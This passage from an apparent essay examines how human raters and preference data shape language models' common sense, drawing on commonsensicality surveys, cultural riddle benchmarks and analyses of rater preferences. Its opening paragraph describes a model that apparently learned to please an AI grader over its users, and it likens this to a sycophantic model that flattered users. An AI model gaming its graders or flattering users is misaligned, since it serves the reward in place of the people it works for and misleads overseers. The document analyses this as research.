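Mowshowitz also observes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wants it. If so, the model can work out another party's standards and does not lack the ability to understand intentions. This would fit the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, and it resembles Wentworth's worry that a system trained on approval will aim at whatever produces the approval. GPT-6.2 Astra may have learned to please its graders, much as the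 sycophantic GPT-4o of 2025 had learned to please its users. A simple check would be to have the model write down what the user wants before it begins, as Jo did with the car wash. If it describes the request correctly and then does something else, its training has taught it to follow another goal, and more knowledge about people would not help.

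## Surveys of what people agree is common sense

Raters who think about the car-wash question will choose "drive", but many everyday judgements are less clear. If people disagree about what is common sense, preference data can't convey a single version of it, and a model that learned perfectly from its raters would learn either a mixture of their opinions or the majority opinion.

### A measure based on agreement

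Definitions of common sense tend to be circular. In the usual version, common sense is what all sensible people believe, and sensible people are those who have common sense (Liu, 2024, in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, slides on the study described next). To avoid deciding in advance who is sensible, Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, asked people whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. A statement counts as common sense to the degree that people give the same answer to the first question and expect others to give it too.

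Write p for the share of people who agree with a statement. Its consensus score is

c = 2 × |p − ½|,

which is 0 if people split evenly and 1 if they all agree or all disagree. Its awareness score, a, is the share of people who correctly predict what the majority thinks. The two combine into the statement's "commonsensicality":

m = √(c × a).

For example, 19 of 22 people agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 of the 22 expected most others to agree. That gives c = 0.73, a = 0.95 and m = 0.83. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives c = 0.14. Even if all 21 had predicted the majority correctly, m would have been only 0.38.

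Whiting and Watts recruited 2,046 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person rated 50 statements chosen at random from 4,407, so each statement received about 23 ratings. The statements came from news articles, campaign emails, books of aphorisms, the common-sense collections ConceptNet and ATOMIC, and people the researchers asked for examples.

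Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest. Statements about technology, natural science and geography scored well, while those about philosophy, social science and religion scored poorly. A person's age, education and politics made little difference to how often they agreed with the majority and correctly predicted its view. Penn Today reports that people who were better at reading others' thoughts and feelings scored higher.

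### How many people share how much

Whiting and Watts also took 50 statements from across the range of scores and looked for the largest group of people who gave matching answers to a given share of them. According to Liu, only about 8 per cent of people agreed on a quarter of the statements, and almost nobody agreed on half. Nobody had rated every statement, so the researchers trained a model on the 102,300 real ratings to fill in the missing ones. The model tended to overestimate agreement, so the true figures are probably lower.

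These figures are consistent with two people usually agreeing. If 90 per cent of people give the common answer to each statement, independently of their other answers, only 28 per cent will give it to every one of 12 statements, and only 7 per cent to every one of 25. The test was also strict. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an account by the researchers' own laboratory, explains that a match had to cover both a person's opinion and that person's guess about others. Almost a third of the full collection consists of aphorisms and campaign emails, which many people would not call common sense.

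Raters can therefore convey a fairly uniform common sense about objects, but a much less uniform one about how to live or treat other people, and they may not notice the difference. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* reports experiments on how people understand words for things like animals and politicians. Participants typically expected about two thirds of others to share their answer. This held across most levels of actual agreement, even where almost nobody else gave the same answer. So a company that tells its raters to choose what most people would prefer may still get the raters' personal preferences.

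### Language models take the survey

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, put the same two questions to 35 language models, including GPT-5 and some models small enough to run on a laptop. They first treated each model as another survey respondent. A model's consensus score was the share of statements on which it agreed with the human majority, and its awareness score was the share on which it correctly predicted the majority's answer. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, so scores of 80 and 85 per cent would give √(0.80 × 0.85), or about 82 per cent.

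| Model | Weights public? | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | Yes | 82.3 |
| Mistral-Large | No | 81.3 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 version | No | 80.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | Yes | 80.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 76.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | No | 61.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Yes | 46.5 |

The researchers compared each model with each person by scoring both on the 50 statements that the person had rated. Mixtral-8x22B scored higher than 64.5 per cent of people, but 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median. Claude 3 Opus, then one of the strongest models available, scored higher than only about a third of people.

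The second approach treats a model as a population. If the model answers "yes" with 70 per cent probability, the researchers imagine a society in which 70 per cent of people say yes, and calculate each statement's score in that society. Some of the results for GPT-3.5 were odd. In its imaginary society, 95 per cent of people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, but only 40 per cent expected others to agree, so the statement scored 0.60 instead of 0.83.

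Across all the statements, the best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.41 to 0.43. GPT-3.5 reached 0.33, and the later, more capable GPT-4o only 0.13. By comparison, the scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated with each other at 0.60.

### Why small models did well

The most surprising result came from Flan-T5-XXL, which matched GPT-4 as a respondent and came close to the top as a population, even though it has only about 11 billion parameters and was probably trained on far less text than competing models. Within a family of models, scores rose by an average of 8.6 points with each tenfold increase in size, so the explanation must lie in how developers trained the different families.

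Nguyen, Watts and Whiting suspect that post-training is partly responsible for the models' poor results when they are used to simulate populations. Instruction fine-tuning and preference training push a model towards the one answer that earns the highest reward, so its probabilities move close to 0 or 1 and it stops representing the people who would disagree. This can't fully explain the results, because Mixtral-8x7B was among the three best models even though its scores also bunched at the extremes. An assistant doesn't need to know what share of people would agree in order to recommend driving to the car wash, but that information would be useful when somebody asks whether it is rude to arrive twenty minutes late.

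The test's scoring of individual models may also penalise careful ones. Claude 3 Opus disagreed that 80 per cent of success is showing up, but correctly predicted that most people would agree. It lost points for the first answer, although two changed votes among the 21 raters would have reversed the majority. The models' own answers differed from their predictions of what most people would say about 10 per cent of the time, mostly on aphorisms. An assistant that predicts what people believe without necessarily sharing the belief seems at least as sensible as one that agrees with a bare majority.

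### Common sense in other places

All of these raters were English-speaking residents of one country. A Persian taxi driver may tell a passenger that the ride is free, but the passenger should insist on paying, and the driver accepts after a few polite refusals. Iranians call this courtesy taarof. IBM's *New research reveals AI's cultural blindspots* describes a test of 450 such scenes. Native Persian speakers responded appropriately 81.8 per cent of the time, people who had grown up around the language without full immersion 60 per cent, and people with no Iranian background 42.3 per cent. Five leading models scored 40 to 48 per cent below the native speakers, which put them close to the people with no Iranian background.

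The test used only 33 people, but it shows how preference data could teach the wrong norm. An American rater who has never heard of taarof would probably prefer the reply that thanks the driver for the free ride. Adding more American raters would make the model more likely to give that reply. Delphi's mistake about eating with the left hand in India may have had a similar cause.

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Cohere Labs, part of the Canadian AI company Cohere, covers many more communities, with 6,191 original riddles written in 51 languages by 167 volunteers in 45 countries. One German riddle asks for the name of the German 9/11. Germans write the day before the month, so 9/11 is 9 November, the date the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. They call it *Schicksalstag*, the day of fate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة كندية* reports that only one of 28 models solved the riddle,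 while seven answered with the attacks on the Twin Towers.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, with 79.4 per cent of its answers correct, followed by GPT-5.5 with 76.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 66.0. But Gemini scored below 50 per cent in six of the 57 communities whose results native speakers had checked, and no model got above 22 per cent on the riddles in Lumasaba, from Uganda, or Mongondow, from Indonesia. On American riddles in English, the median model scored 73 per cent. Language explains only part of the gap, since translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English reduced the difference from communities with widely used languages by about a fifth.

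Some of the failures were in applying knowledge. The answer to a Kenyan riddle about the "home of the Lunatic Express" is the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models named the railway itself. Their answers fitted the nickname but not the word "home", much as other models' answers took account of the distance to the car wash but not the errand. Letting GPT-5.5 search the web lowered its score by 11.8 points, so looking up more facts isn't a reliable remedy. The prompt also told the models to answer "I don't know" if they didn't know, but they did so in only 0.8 per cent of the answers that people or simple rules had scored.

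The riddles are harder than a test of common sense needs to be. The writers aimed for tricky questions, and 46 per cent of those who answered a survey had tried their riddles on AI tools to adjust the difficulty. One riddle requires the name of a Sudanese woman known as the Gazelle of Al-Masalma, which a sensible person in Khartoum might not know. For most communities, one or two people wrote the riddles, so a low score may partly reflect an individual writer's style.

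Even physical common sense is partly local. *Global PIQA* (2025) covers 116 language varieties, and more than half of the questions in one of its two parts mention local foods, customs or other features of a particular culture. The best models do well on it overall, which suggests that pretraining already supplies much of this knowledge, at least for everyday objects. Post-training may do little to reinforce it. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) classified the data developers use at each stage and found that explicit references to culture decline sharply after pretraining.

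### What raters reward

Raters also differ in what they want from an answer. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. For each pair of answers, they turned both texts into lists of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a network to represent each difference using about four of 32 features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

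| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without first asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | States a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
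| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite answer without qualifications | +8 |

LMArena is a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Its users tended to vote against refusals, even when the request was harmful and the other model had complied. This is not surprising, since the voters had made the requests themselves. Annotators for HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, preferred that the model refuse such requests. Jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and less likely to be preferred in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix datasets like these, which trains the model on contradictory preferences.

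The result for sustainability shows how sensible raters can produce misleading data. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. The raters had used common sense to reject an answer that missed the point. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically left-wing or centrist. A reward model might still learn to penalize mentions of the environment, even when somebody asks how to reduce the environmental impact of a flight. The preference for unprompted advice could similarly teach a model never to ask which of two things a user means.

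On average, these features captured about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's predictive power. They predict raters' choices but may not have caused them. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so their results describe matters of taste and judgement.

### Preferences that depend on the asking

A rater's choice can also depend on beliefs about the system being trained. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people pairs of videos of a self-driving car. In each pair, one car drove more cautiously and the other drove faster, in a way that could end badly if the driver made an error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

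People who had seen a video of a crash favoured caution more than people who had seen a video of good driving. The effect was small, with 46 people in each group, and neither group differed reliably from people who had seen no video. The result concerns cars, so it may not carry over to chatbots. Still, it suggests that two raters with the same values can choose differently because one trusts the system more.

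Mistaken beliefs about an agent's abilities can make its training less effective. Dandekar and colleagues simulated agents learning to cross a grid with cliffs at its edge. An agent that never slipped earned an average of 7.9 points when its training labels were based on that fact, but only 3.5 when they were based on the belief that it moved at random half of the time. But for an agent that slipped a tenth of the time, labels based on the belief that it never slipped gave better results than labels based on its true slip rate.

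People can form a preference while they are stating it, as the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic discuss in work that Dandekar and colleagues cite. The order of the options and the wording of the question can then affect the choice. A rater who compares two replies about the car wash can draw on knowledge of cars, but one who compares two equally good birthday messages may have no prior view. The second rater must still pick a winner, and the dataset stores both kinds of choice in the same way.

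### Separating noise from disagreement

Defenders of preference data can reply that not every rating needs to be meaningful, because developers can average many ratings, remove careless ones and model different groups separately.

Averaging works well against random mistakes. Suppose each rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing "drive". A majority of 25 independent raters will choose it about 85 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if a charming tone lowers each rater's chance to 40 per cent, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and a majority of 101 will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

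The survey data allow a rough estimate of how much averaging helps. When Nguyen, Watts and Whiting split their human sample in two, each half had about 12 ratings per statement, and the halves' scores had a correlation of r = 0.60. If the number of ratings grows by a factor of k, the expected correlation between two such samples is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This gives 0.75 for 24 ratings per statement and 0.94 for 120. Small samples therefore cause much of the apparent disagreement about how commonsensical a statement is, and more ratings would remove it. But if opinion on a statement is really split, more ratings will only measure the split more precisely. This may be one reason millions of forum votes did not help WorldPM predict subjective preferences.

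Screening can remove a lot of data. Dandekar and colleagues began with 259 participants and kept the 146 who strongly preferred normal driving to crashing or running a red light and were extremely confident about it. Such checks work when the researchers already know the right answer.

The same is true of correcting labels. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes and tested whether it could pick a safe answer out of four. It succeeded 8.9 per cent of the time, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. After they reversed the 1,000 votes that most clearly went against a refusal, it succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time and did no worse on other tests. A small correction can evidently repair a large dataset. But the voters had not been careless, and the researchers overruled them using a standard that the votes did not contain.

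When people really disagree, the natural remedy is to model each person separately. In the Community Alignment dataset, most annotators preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues adjusted this one preference for each person, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, which improved their predictions by at most 1.1 per cent. The gain was reliable but small, perhaps because layout is a small part of what people care about.

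Separate groups may matter more for norms and local knowledge. In 19 of the riddle communities, a second native speaker marked some of the same answers as the first. Their agreement on which were correct was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So people from one community can judge consistently what outsiders get wrong, although having a reference answer helped these markers. Nguyen, Hu and colleagues also found an inexpensive way to locate doubtful cases, using two AI judges. The human markers disagreed 27 per cent of the time where the AI judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, compared with about 3 per cent where the AI judges agreed. Developers could send the doubtful cases to more people from the relevant community instead of buying more ratings of everything.

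These methods don't help if raters are answering a different question from the one the developer cares about. For 24 of the models in their survey, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting compared the common-sense score with the model's rating on LMArena, which is based on millions of votes. The correlation was 0.22, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models, though a moderate correlation remains possible. Voters preferred one version of GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 about 63 per cent of the time, but their common-sense scores were close, at 78.4 and 76.8 per cent. More votes would measure more precisely which model people like, but to find out which one gives advice that works, developers would have to ask raters whether the plan would get the car washed, or ask users again after they had tried it.
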